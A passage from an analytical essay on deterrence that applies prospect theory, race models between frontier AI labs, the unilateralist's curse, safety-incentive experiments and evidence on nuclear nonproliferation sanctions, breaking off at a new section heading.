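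Suppose the target already has the 40 and regards it as its own, and the deterrer orders it to give the 40 up. The target loses 40 if it complies, stays where it is if it defies the order and goes unpunished, and ends up 100 down if it is punished. These are the same figures as in the parity case, so the threshold probability of punishment is again 0.49. Deterring the target from acquiring the 40 would have required a probability of only 0.14. If the target judged its options by their average outcomes, the threshold would be 0.40 in both cases.

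The political scientist Etel Solingen makes a similar point about nuclear programmes in a paper summarised in *Real-World Nuclear Decision Making* (Knopf, Harrington and Pomper, 2016). People demand more money to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Solingen suggests that sanctions have to be harsher to make a state give up a working uranium-enrichment capability than to make it agree not to build one. This is a hypothesis, and a state with a working plant also has more to lose even without the endowment effect. Under either explanation, the deterrer does better to make the threat before the state builds the plant.

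### Berejikian's deterrence games

The calculations so far deal with one party making one choice. Berejikian (2002), in *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, accepted that the incentives in three typical deterrence games capture much of what matters in deterrence, but replaced the rational players with players who follow prospect theory. In the reworked model, deterrence succeeds under new conditions and fails for reasons that contradict the conventional account.

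Berejikian later extended the approach to bargaining and cooperation in a book. According to a review of the book, *International Relations Under Risk* (2005), Berejikian dropped the assumptions that a government's preferences don't depend on how its options are described and that it values its final position rather than the change in its position. Without these assumptions, the model can explain why a government reverses its preferences or takes a gamble that a maximiser would refuse.

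The game of Chicken, which *Perfect Deterrence Theory* describes as the underlying metaphor for nuclear relations in one school of deterrence theory, shows where prospect theory can make a difference. Each side can press or yield, and the worst outcome for both is that both press. Prospect theory doesn't change the choice of a government that is certain how its opponent will respond, because the theory's value function never turns a better outcome into a worse one. *Risk, Deterrence, and Prospect Theory* (Taquechel, 2022) reviews work by Metzger and Rieger, who accordingly found that prospect theory changes equilibria in which players randomise but not those in which each player settles on one definite move.

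In the running example, a challenger who presses wins 40 if the defender yields and loses 60 if the defender stands firm. A challenger content with its current position backs off once it thinks there is a 14 per cent chance that the defender will stand firm, while one that feels behind backs off only once it thinks the chance is 49 per cent. A threat that the challenger thinks has a 50 per cent chance of being carried out is therefore more than enough to deter the contented challenger but barely enough to deter the other. Berejikian and Florian Justwan likewise concluded that a modestly credible threat should deter a risk-averse state, but that deterring a risk-acceptant one requires a much more credible threat.

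Prospect theory also applies to the defender. If yielding means a certain loss, the defender is more willing to risk a fight, which makes its threat to resist more believable. The worst case is a dispute in which both governments regard the same thing as rightfully theirs, because each is then harder to deter and more willing to fight.

### Overconfidence and very small odds

Prospect theory describes how people distort odds they know. An overconfident target starts with the wrong odds, so the deterrer should adjust p for that error before applying any weights. Knopf and colleagues trace overconfidence to a habit of keeping evidence that fits an existing story and discounting the rest, and call it a frequent weakness of otherwise rational elites.

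If a target believes the chance of punishment is some fraction of the true figure, the true chance has to reach the threshold divided by that fraction. Suppose the target halves the true chance. The contented target then holds back when the true chance is above 0.28, a target that goes by averages when it is above 0.80, and the target that feels behind only when it is above 0.98. If the last of these thought the chance was a third of its true value, even certain punishment would not deter it at L = 60. (The fractions here are invented. An analyst could estimate one from how a leader's past forecasts turned out.)

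Errors can also go the other way. *More Options for Quantifying Deterrence and Reducing Critical Infrastructure Risk* (Taquechel and Lewis, 2016) reviews ways to model attackers and describes a scheme that classes those unsure of a target's vulnerability as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. A pessimist who doubled the true chance would be easier to deter than any of the thresholds imply.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small odds or ignore them altogether, and they recommend their weighting formula only for chances between about 5 and 95 per cent. If a deterrer can offer only a 2 per cent chance of punishment, L would have to be 1,960 to deter the target in the example, going by averages. If the target sees today's position as normal and the formula still holds, about 320 is enough. If the target treats 2 per cent as zero, the habit Vick described, no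 punishment will deter it. A deterrer who cannot tell which applies should spend on detection before harsher punishment.

Ignoring small risks does the most harm when a project involves many of them. Suppose a laboratory has to take 30 steps, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of exposure, and ignores the risk each time. The chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.98^30, or 45 per cent. Those odds would deter both the contented target and the target that goes by averages, if they looked at the project as a whole. Knopf and colleagues describe this habit of judging risks one at a time as narrow framing, and report that elites are generally better at avoiding it but still succumb when the broader view conflicts with what they want. A deterrer can help counter it by stating the odds of exposure for the whole project.

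### Finding the reference point

This calculation depends on knowing what the target regards as normal. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory of framing is available, so the analyst has to supply this reference point, and changing it can change the result.

| Position that feels normal | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Today's position | 0.14 |
| 20 above today's | 0.35 |
| 40 above today's (parity) | 0.49 |
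| 80 above today's | 0.44 |

The last row shows that more ambition does not always make a target harder to deter. The value curve is straighter far from the reference point, so the answer moves back towards 0.40.

Analysts can also choose a reference point after the event to fit whatever happened, and sometimes they disagree about which option was the gamble. Morielle Lotan found that nuclear personnel often hesitated to pass on warnings of an attack or to carry out launch orders because they feared a false alarm. Lotan and Janice Gross Stein thought this counted against prospect theory, which predicts that people facing a terrible loss will take the risky option, in this case launching. Knopf and colleagues replied that waiting may have been the gamble, since the operators were betting that the warning was false. If prospect theory can explain both launching and waiting, then observing either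 one doesn't support the theory.

The best answer to this objection is to decide in advance what counts as a loss, as Berejikian and Justwan did in *Testing a Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* (2019). They used a dataset of rivalries between pairs of states from 1816 to 1999 and worked out the best and worst sets of allies each state could have had. They classed a state as facing gains if its actual alliances were in the upper half of that range, and as facing losses if they were in the lower half.

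In Knopf and colleagues' account of the results, deterrence failed more often when one or both states faced losses. States whose security was worsening were also more likely to start military disputes, contrary to the usual view that rising powers are the main challengers. Nuclear weapons did not help deter states facing losses, which were even more likely to challenge a defender that had them.

Berejikian and Justwan could not pick a convenient reference point for each crisis, so their results are better evidence than a collection of reinterpreted cases. But they measured the quality of a state's alliances, not how its leaders felt about them. In the ordinary rational model, poor and worsening alliances also lower a state's value of holding back, S, which would make it more willing to fight now. The results therefore don't show which theory is correct, but they do support Berejikian and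 Justwan's practical advice to avoid making the other side feel less secure, because it follows from both theories.

### From students to governments

In *Homo Atomicus*, Harrington and Downer argue more generally against using behavioural economics in nuclear strategy. They argue that leaders facing nuclear war have clear stakes, expert advice and strong reasons to think carefully, unlike a student choosing between hypothetical bets. Anne Harrington had considered the approach before criticising it, having helped to write the 2016 report on real-world nuclear decisions.

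Defenders of prospect theory have some evidence that its patterns persist when stakes are high. Kachelmeier and Shehata ran experiments with master's students in Beijing, who earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session of the best-paid version. The students still valued a 5 per cent chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. Tversky and Kahneman also cite a study in which experienced oil executives showed the usual pattern of attitudes to risk when making large but hypothetical decisions. In their own test of 156 money managers, 53 per cent made choices that broke a basic rule of expected utility. They argue that people can spend a lifetime in a competitive environment without learning to avoid framing effects.

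This evidence makes it hard to argue that the theory describes only unpaid students. But it is weaker on losses, which matter most to a deterrer. The Beijing students chose among chances to win, so their choices are not evidence of how a target would respond to a certain loss. They also showed little of the caution the theory predicts when winning was fairly likely. Evidence from high-stakes choices supports the overweighting of small chances better than it supports the rest of the theory.

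Harrington and Downer share Knopf's concern that average behaviour is a poor guide to a single decision, and add that in nuclear strategy one exception could be catastrophic. This concern applies fully to the figures of 0.14 and 0.49, which use the medians of 25 people. It applies less to a deterrer who only wants to know which way the threshold is likely to move and who prepares for an error. It also counts against using the rational model to forecast a single choice, though Harrington and Downer suggest that strategists may gain more from "doubling down" on rationality.

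Their last objection is that psychologists study individuals, not states, and that we cannot assume a ministry is loss-averse just because the people who work there are. Stein, whose work applies psychology to deterrence, agrees that findings about individuals do not transfer easily to states. One reply is to apply the theory to the people who decide and then ask how their votes combine. Suppose one cabinet member has a threshold of 0.14 and another has a threshold of 0.49. Both put the chance of punishment at 0.30, so only the first is deterred. If either can veto the act, the cabinet holds back. If either can order it alone, the cabinet goes ahead. In this case, knowing the voting rule helps more in predicting the decision than a better estimate of loss aversion would.

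Knopf and colleagues concluded overall that behavioural economics does not yet provide a coherent, predictive model on which a strategy could be based alone. They still found it useful for drawing attention to how others see their own situation.

### What applied models add

Researchers who model the defence of ports and other infrastructure have used prospect theory to check whether their advice depends on how an attacker thinks. Taquechel uses notional data to model an attacker with seven ways of shipping a weapon through foreign and American ports. The reference point is a $4 million loss to the defender, the most the attacker could inflict, so every option falls short of it.

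Prospect theory leaves the ranking of the seven options essentially unchanged. The best option's share of the attacker's intent falls from 0.343 under expected utility to 0.153 under prospect theory, which seems to make the attacker far less choosy, but the drop comes from the scaling. Taquechel raises each shortfall to the power of 0.88 and multiplies it by 2.25, then divides it by the original $4 million. If the $4 million goes through the same formula, the best option's share is about 0.34 again. The model also applies the value function to averages that have already been calculated, doesn't weight the probabilities, and gives the attacker no option of not attacking. It offers some reassurance about which port to protect first, but little information about whether the attacker will attack at all.

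Taquechel and Lewis asked whether a defender should publicise its security spending or hide it. The answer depended on how they assumed the attacker ranks options. For example, if the attacker is set on a single target, hiding the spending may not change the expected risk. They used hypothetical data and call for more research before anyone generalises from the results.

The most useful technique comes from Merrick and Leclerc, whose study of container screening Taquechel also reviews. Their attacker chooses between smuggling a radiological device and conventional weapons. They calculated the level of loss aversion at which the attacker would switch, rather than settling on one figure, and worked out what share of containers to screen for attackers on either side of that level.

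A deterrer can treat the reference point in the same way. With a gain of 40, a loss of 60 and a 40 per cent chance of punishment, the threat in the running example stops working once the target's idea of normal is about 26 above its present position. The analyst therefore only has to judge whether the target feels more or less than 26 behind. If the evidence is unclear, the deterrer can strengthen the threat or narrow the gap.

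## What a race does to a threat

A target with G = 40 and L = 60 has a deterrence threshold of 0.40 only if it loses nothing by holding back. In a race, a rival may use the delay to win. Suppose the target expects to be 30 worse off if it waits while the rival goes ahead, allowing for the chance that the rival fails. S is then −30, and the threshold rises to (40 + 30) / (40 + 60) = 0.70. This increase doesn't depend on reference points, because the target is only comparing averages. A 0.50 chance of punishment would no longer deter it. Without better detection, the deterrer would have to raise L above 100 to restore the threat.

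How much the target loses by waiting depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead. If the target thinks that chance is only one in five, it loses 6 on average by waiting and its threshold is 0.46, so the 0.50 threat works again. Suppose two competitors in this position face the same threat. If each expects the other to hold back, both have a threshold of 0.40 and hold back. Their thresholds rise to 0.70 if each expects the other to go ahead, and then both go ahead. Any chance of punishment between 0.40 and 0.70 can produce either result, so the deterrer has to convince each competitor that the other will also be deterred.

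In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three AI laboratories to ask how much of their speed comes from the contest for first place. The labs are moving from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every field, and a catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three. The transition takes 18 months in the baseline scenario, and would take 69 under a shared rule on how much computing power the labs put into research. The total hazard at racing speed is about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and one more month of delay would cut it by 0.083. A lab that merely wanted its money sooner, and ignored the danger to the other two, would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by only 0.0075. Gan attributes the difference to the contest. These figures describe a scenario and are not measurements. Gan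 took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race that fast.

### When the disaster would strike everyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very dangerous technology won't deter its own developers if the disaster would hit every competitor alike.

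Suppose two competitors can each deploy a technology worth V, which has a chance q of being safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster that costs each of them D, whichever one deployed it. Deploying costs K, and the competitor that goes second gets a share h of any prize. The two options are then worth

deploying first: (1 − h)qV − (1 − q)D − K

letting the rival deploy: hqV − (1 − q)D

The expected cost of the disaster, (1 − q)D, is in both lines, so it disappears when the competitor compares them. Deploying first is better whenever

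V > K / [(1 − 2h)q]

and D is not in that condition at all. For example, let the prize be worth 20, the chance of safety 0.8, the cost of deploying 8 and the loser's share zero.

| Cost of the disaster to each | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 8 |
| 1,000 | −192 | −200 | 8 |

In the last two rows, both competitors expect to lose by deploying, but both would still rather go first. A worse disaster raises L in the threshold formula, which should help deterrence, but it also lowers S enough to cancel the benefit. Tan calls the range of prizes for which competitors deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 10 to 35 when D = 100 and from 10 to 260 when D = 1,000.

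Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a government that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid the war. The value of waiting stays near zero however destructive the war would be, so a larger D makes a first strike less attractive.

A larger potential disaster can even speed up the race if each competitor trusts itself more than its rival to deploy safely. Suppose the competitor in the example thinks it has a 0.8 chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 0.7 chance. With D = 100, letting the rival deploy is now worth −30, so the advantage of going first grows from 8 to 18. With D = 1,000, it grows to 108. Tan calls this increase a "saviour premium", and points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all justified their part in the AI race in roughly this way. By the same arithmetic, a competitor that thought its rival was more careful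 would have a reason to let it win.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows everyone how bad a larger one would be, will not slow the race unless it prompts governments to change the payoffs. That follows if the warning changes only D. But a warning may also lead competitors to think the technology is less likely to work safely, which would lower q, and q is still in the condition. If q fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the lowest prize worth racing for would double from 10 to 20. The competitors would be responding to their lower chance of winning anything rather than to the harm.

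### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan's first remedy is a private liability, which only the competitor that deploys must pay. If it pays P when the technology proves unsafe, and the loser gets no share, deploying first is better only when the prize V exceeds [K + (1 − q)P] / q. The two competitors together lose 2D in a disaster, so with D = 100, their combined gain from deployment is positive only if the prize exceeds (8 + 40) / 0.8 = 60. A liability of 200 gives the individual competitor the same threshold. Tan's general rule is that the liability should be twice the damage to each competitor.

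A deterrer who only wants to stop a particular competitor can use a much smaller liability. The expected liability has to exceed the competitor's advantage from going first, however large the disaster is. The competitor with a prize of 20 gains 8 by going first, so a 20 per cent chance of paying more than 40 outweighs that gain.

The money would be hard to collect after a global catastrophe, because there may be no court and no debtor. Tan proposes that competitors post collateral in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The paper is inconsistent about when they lose it. In the equations they pay only if the technology proves unsafe, but in the text they forfeit the collateral for any uncertified deployment, whatever happens afterwards. This greatly changes the sum required. If forfeiture is certain,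 collateral of 40 has the same effect as a liability of 200 payable only in a disaster.

Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and considers liability most useful for disasters that are severe but survivable, where ordinary legal fines can serve some of the same purpose. Liability also requires an authority over the competitors, such as a government that can make firms post collateral. Two rival great powers have no such authority above them. Tan adds that a leader who expects to dominate everyone afterwards may consider the forfeit worthwhile.

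The second remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize. If the shares are equal, nobody gains by being first. With D = 100, the two competitors gain jointly only from a prize above 60, and a loser's share of about 42 per cent makes racing worthwhile only above that level. With D = 1,000, they gain jointly only above 510, and the share has to be about 49 per cent. Any share above 25 per cent is enough to stop the competitor with a prize of 20. Tan has in mind something like a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to redistribute extraordinary profits from AI.

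The prize-sharing remedy in Tan's model only works if the likely loser believes the winner will share, so it depends on assurance. In the model, competitors race because the winner will dominate the loser militarily, politically and economically, but a winner that powerful could ignore the agreement. The promise is easier to believe between firms under one legal system, or if competitors transfer the shares before anyone has won.

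Tan expects independent monitoring to help early in the race, when it can reassure competitors that nobody is close to finishing. Near the end, monitoring may instead show a laggard that it is about to lose and provoke it into deploying recklessly, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

### Does holding back lower the risk?

The cancellation depends on the assumption that when Tan's competitor holds back, the rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but the world gets no more of that time if the competitor follows than if it leads.

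Suppose instead that if the competitor holds back, there is some chance that nobody deploys. In the example with D = 100, holding back becomes better once that chance exceeds 40 per cent. With D = 1,000, it only has to exceed 4 per cent. The size of the disaster therefore matters again, and if it is very large, even a small chance of stopping the race outweighs the advantage of winning it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which restraint does reduce the danger. Two states are competing to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Each can either race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe, which lowers its chance of winning. The winner's choice determines the risk to both. Whether a state should pause depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would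 be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states, the paper's formulas give these minimum values:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, with more uncertainty about who will win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30 per cent of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a state that considers catastrophe 5 times as bad as victory is good will pause if it expects its rival to pause, and race if it expects its rival to race. The same two outcomes were possible with thresholds of 0.40 and 0.70, and Roussel and colleagues call this a world of "trust". If the ratio is below 1.6, both states race, and if it is above 8.9, both pause without needing trust. A state with a clear lead may be willing to pause whatever its rival does, but the rival may treat the pause as a chance to catch up.

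The gap between 1.6 and 8.9 arises because pausing alone does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses cuts its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, but the overall chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent. If pausing did not lower that chance at all, no catastrophe would be bad enough to justify it, which is Tan's result. The logic is the same in both papers, but they differ on how much one competitor's restraint changes the total risk.

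The moratorium model also favors restraint by assuming that a state that pauses can still win, and that there is no danger if it does. A real moratorium might end with the safety problem unsolved, or with a third country in the lead. Roussel and colleagues also argue that catastrophe is increasingly seen as worse, citing opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the creation of government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't establish that any leader considers catastrophe several times as bad as victory is good. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is less hopeful, and suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

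Firms may be able to restrain one another without a treaty. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and other American AI executives supported him. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when profit-seeking firms would do this voluntarily. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses steadily. If the leading firm advances beyond what is safe, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause therefore helps because safety research catches up in the meantime, and the rival may also stop once it has drawn level, since it has as much to lose.

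Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and when the risk is high enough, perpetual racing no longer is. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Making internal progress visible may therefore strengthen deterrence even if the punishment stays the same.

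Gan is more pessimistic. When one of the three labs adopts the slower pace, the other two slow down only partly, and the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule. Two differences between the models help explain the contrasting results. Gan's labs choose a research effort once and compete for a final prize, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continually in a race with no end point. A race with a decisive winner and little transparency looks more like Gan's model.

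This affects what a deterrer should ask competitors to do. At the end of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chip maker Nvidia, signed a White House accord on superintelligence that commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from speeding up. In the 75 per cent scenario, making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe to 54 per cent, while a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 per cent.

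### One misjudgement among ten

Competitors also disagree about how dangerous a project is, and it takes only one optimist to launch it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations in which any one of several actors can go ahead alone. If each of N actors has an independent chance p of wrongly judging the project safe, the chance that at least one does is

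1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. For that to fall to 10 per cent, each actor's chance of error would have to be about 1 per cent. The group faces this risk even though, in the paper's model, every actor wants what is best for everyone and their estimates are right on average, because the actor with the highest estimate decides what happens.

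One example in Bostrom and colleagues' paper is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission might produce an enormous explosion. He at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

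If a threat stops each of ten competitors nine times out of ten, and the failures are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. The others may then conclude that they now have more to lose by waiting, and the threat may stop deterring them too.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that competitors err independently. Competitors who rely on the same tests and experts will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance that anyone misjudged the project would fall back to 10 per cent, but if one did, all ten would, and nobody would be left to object.

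Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing evidence where possible, and otherwise setting a higher bar for acting alone. An actor that favours a project everyone else has rejected should ask whether it is the one making the mistake. In their example, the actors' errors are as large as the real variation between projects, and an actor should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations when there are two actors, or more than 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that people treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in all agents. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational actors can avoid it by adjusting their estimates. But actors in a race have a reason to lower the bar, because they expect to lose if they are too cautious.

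Giving every actor a veto produces the opposite error, in which the most pessimistic actor blocks worthwhile projects.

### A race between volunteers

These models assume that competitors work out what benefits them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do in a simple race. Online volunteers played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it.

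A winner who had taken risks could then suffer a setback and lose everything. For someone who had chosen unsafe development in every round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. It was proportionally lower for those who had chosen it less often. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two questions, meaning that they had publicly committed themselves to their predictions. They expected people to play more safely with a 90 per cent risk than with a 60 per cent risk, and found no difference. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played, and it didn't. They added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that the first participants had not behaved as their model predicted. This group did play unsafely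 somewhat more often. (One caption in the paper has the difference the wrong way round, judging by the test statistics and the regression results.)

The payoffs suggest why the step from 60 to 90 per cent changed so little. This is what a player would earn on average over nine rounds by making the same choice every time:

| Maximum risk | Rival always safe: play safe | Rival always safe: play unsafe | Rival always unsafe: play safe | Rival always unsafe: play unsafe |
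|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60 per cent | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90 per cent | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At both higher levels, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, whether safe or unsafe. At 10 per cent, unsafe play is always better. This is only a rough guide because real players could mix their choices, but it suggests that increasing a punishment may have little effect unless it changes the best reply to an unsafe rival.

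The paper's best-known findings come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after the preregistered predictions had failed. People's odds of playing unsafely roughly doubled if their rival had just done so, and those who started unsafely were more likely to continue. The effect of the rival's last move is large and consistent with the payoffs, but it narrowly misses the conventional threshold for significance in the preregistered regression (p = 0.057).

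The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the most detailed analyses, after a round in which both players had played safe, those who were ahead were less likely to turn unsafe. This effect was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not in the other (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play unsafely. These results don't show that a rival's move or a poor position caused the behaviour, because both depend on what happened earlier in the game.

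The experiment also doesn't test Tan's cancellation, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In that respect the setback is more like private liability than a shared disaster. Read that way, the result is discouraging for liability as a deterrent, since players often chose unsafe development even when they could lose everything they had won.

### The same race with language models

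In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent replication. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. Among seven models, the figure ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Most models' play fell into one or two patterns, whereas people's play covered all eleven that the researchers identified. People responded mainly to the rival's last move. Some models did too, but others responded more to the stated level of risk or to the gap between the players.

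Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, and the results make it hard to interpret the choices as strategy. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 685 questions. It correctly answered 97 per cent of those about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move changed the state of play and 17 per cent of those that required calculating an expected payoff. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game changed the model's choices in six comparisons when P meant safe, but in none when Q meant safe.

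The detailed comprehension test covered only that one small model, so the larger ones may have understood the game better. Still, an analyst using language models to simulate how competitors would respond to a threat should first test whether the models can keep track of the race, and then whether their choices stay the same when the labels change. Even a model that passes both tests would be a poor substitute for a government or a firm if it always plays the same way.

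### When competitors punish each other

If people respond more to their rivals than to distant risks, rivals may be able to enforce safety themselves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies this with an evolutionary model, in which developers gradually copy whatever has been most successful. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones, but an unsafe winner has probability r of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

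When the prize is large and all developers are unsafe, they progress s times as fast as if they were all safe but keep the benefit only with probability 1 − r. The group therefore does better by being safe when s(1 − r) < 1. Safe behaviour spreads by itself only when 3s(1 − r) < 1. This condition is stricter because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe developer it meets. With s = 1.5, safety is better for the group when r is above 0.33 but spreads by itself only when r is above 0.78. Between these values, developers drift into unsafe behaviour that leaves them all worse off.

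Han and colleagues then allowed safe developers to punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, though this also slowed the punishers. In practice, punishment might mean reporting misconduct, refusing to collaborate or, more harshly, sabotage. It made unsafe behaviour less common in the middle range, even when it slowed the punishers a lot, provided that it slowed the unsafe developers enough. When it brought both to a halt, punishment prevailed over unsafe development throughout the middle range.

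Strong punishment that placed little burden on the punisher did harm when r was below 0.33, because it suppressed fast development that was better for the group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewarding safe developers by helping them move faster avoided the problem, although it was usually less effective than punishment in the middle range of r. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

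A later paper by an overlapping team, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), proposes another solution. In its model, developers choose whether to promise to develop safely, and only those who break the promise are punished. When the risk was low, most declined to promise and developed quickly. In much of the middle range of risk, developers who made the promise, kept it and punished those who broke it came to dominate. They developed safely only with others who had also promised, so refusing to promise brought no advantage. The results were similar whether competitors or an outside institution punished the promise-breakers.

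The experiment with volunteers gives some reason for caution about these sharp boundaries. It used the same speeds, and its 60 and 90 per cent groups fall on either side of the 0.78 line. The original model predicts mostly unsafe behaviour in the 60 per cent group and mostly safe behaviour in the 90 per cent group, but the volunteers behaved much the same in both.

The warning about over-regulation also depends on who suffers from a disaster. In both papers, a disaster wipes out only the winnings of the developer that took the risk. If it also ruined competitors or people outside the race, a fast and unsafe technology would stop being worthwhile at a much lower level of risk. A scheme that lets developers decline to promise would then leave the most dangerous developers free to continue.

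## Choosing between sanctions, attack and inducement against a state's programme

Governments have been trying to stop one another from building nuclear weapons since 1945, so nuclear programmes are the best evidence on how a state responds to threats while it is building a decisive technology. This evidence is also relevant to anyone considering strikes on a rival's AI data centres. More than thirty states have pursued nuclear weapons, and nine still have them (Petrovics 2021, *The Right Tool for the Job*). Outsiders have tried to stop these programmes with sanctions (restrictions on trade, aid or finance), military attacks, and inducements such as help with civilian nuclear power.

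### The programmes that never began

Sanctions have rarely stopped nuclear weapons programmes already under way. In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that they had ended only 3 of 22. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. But in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of the book, Matthew Fuhrmann points out that nobody would judge a speed limit only by the drivers who got tickets. Miller's count leaves out every government that wanted a bomb and gave up the idea because it expected sanctions.

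Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five have already factored in the sanctions and start anyway. If sanctions then stop one of the five, they appear to work 20 per cent of the time, although the policy has stopped 16 of the 20 governments. This is the selection effect that Fearon described for military crises.

Nobody can count the programmes that never began, so in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) Miller looked for indirect signs of them, using a sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new dataset of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that required such sanctions, which made the threat credible. Miller found that countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or protection then became less likely to start a programme, as we would expect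 if the threat mattered. He argues that since then only isolated, inward-looking governments, which sanctions are least likely to move, have pursued nuclear weapons. The success rate of sanctions that are actually imposed is therefore low partly because the threat had already deterred other governments.

Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the discussion, objected that Miller mostly infers the effect of sanctions from what governments did, with little evidence of what their leaders said to one another. Miller accepted this and blamed a lack of declassified documents. Macdonald also noted that exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the same decade to restrict sales of nuclear technology. Miller replied that export controls would not explain why countries firmly aligned with the United States stopped starting programmes while other countries kept starting them. The security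 of American protection does not seem enough to explain this either, since South Korea had that protection in the early 1970s and started a programme anyway.

Jayita Sarkar doubted that the sanctions laws achieved much, because Washington made exceptions. For example, the United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help. Miller conceded that enforcement had been uneven, but replied that Washington had rarely threatened or used sanctions against nuclear programmes before 1964 and turned to them much more often afterwards, even against allies.

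Miller's evidence is good enough to conclude that nuclear sanctions sometimes work, but not to estimate how many bombs they prevented. It also supports announcing a penalty before a programme exists, preferably in a law that a later government would find awkward to ignore.

### When sanctions stop a running programme

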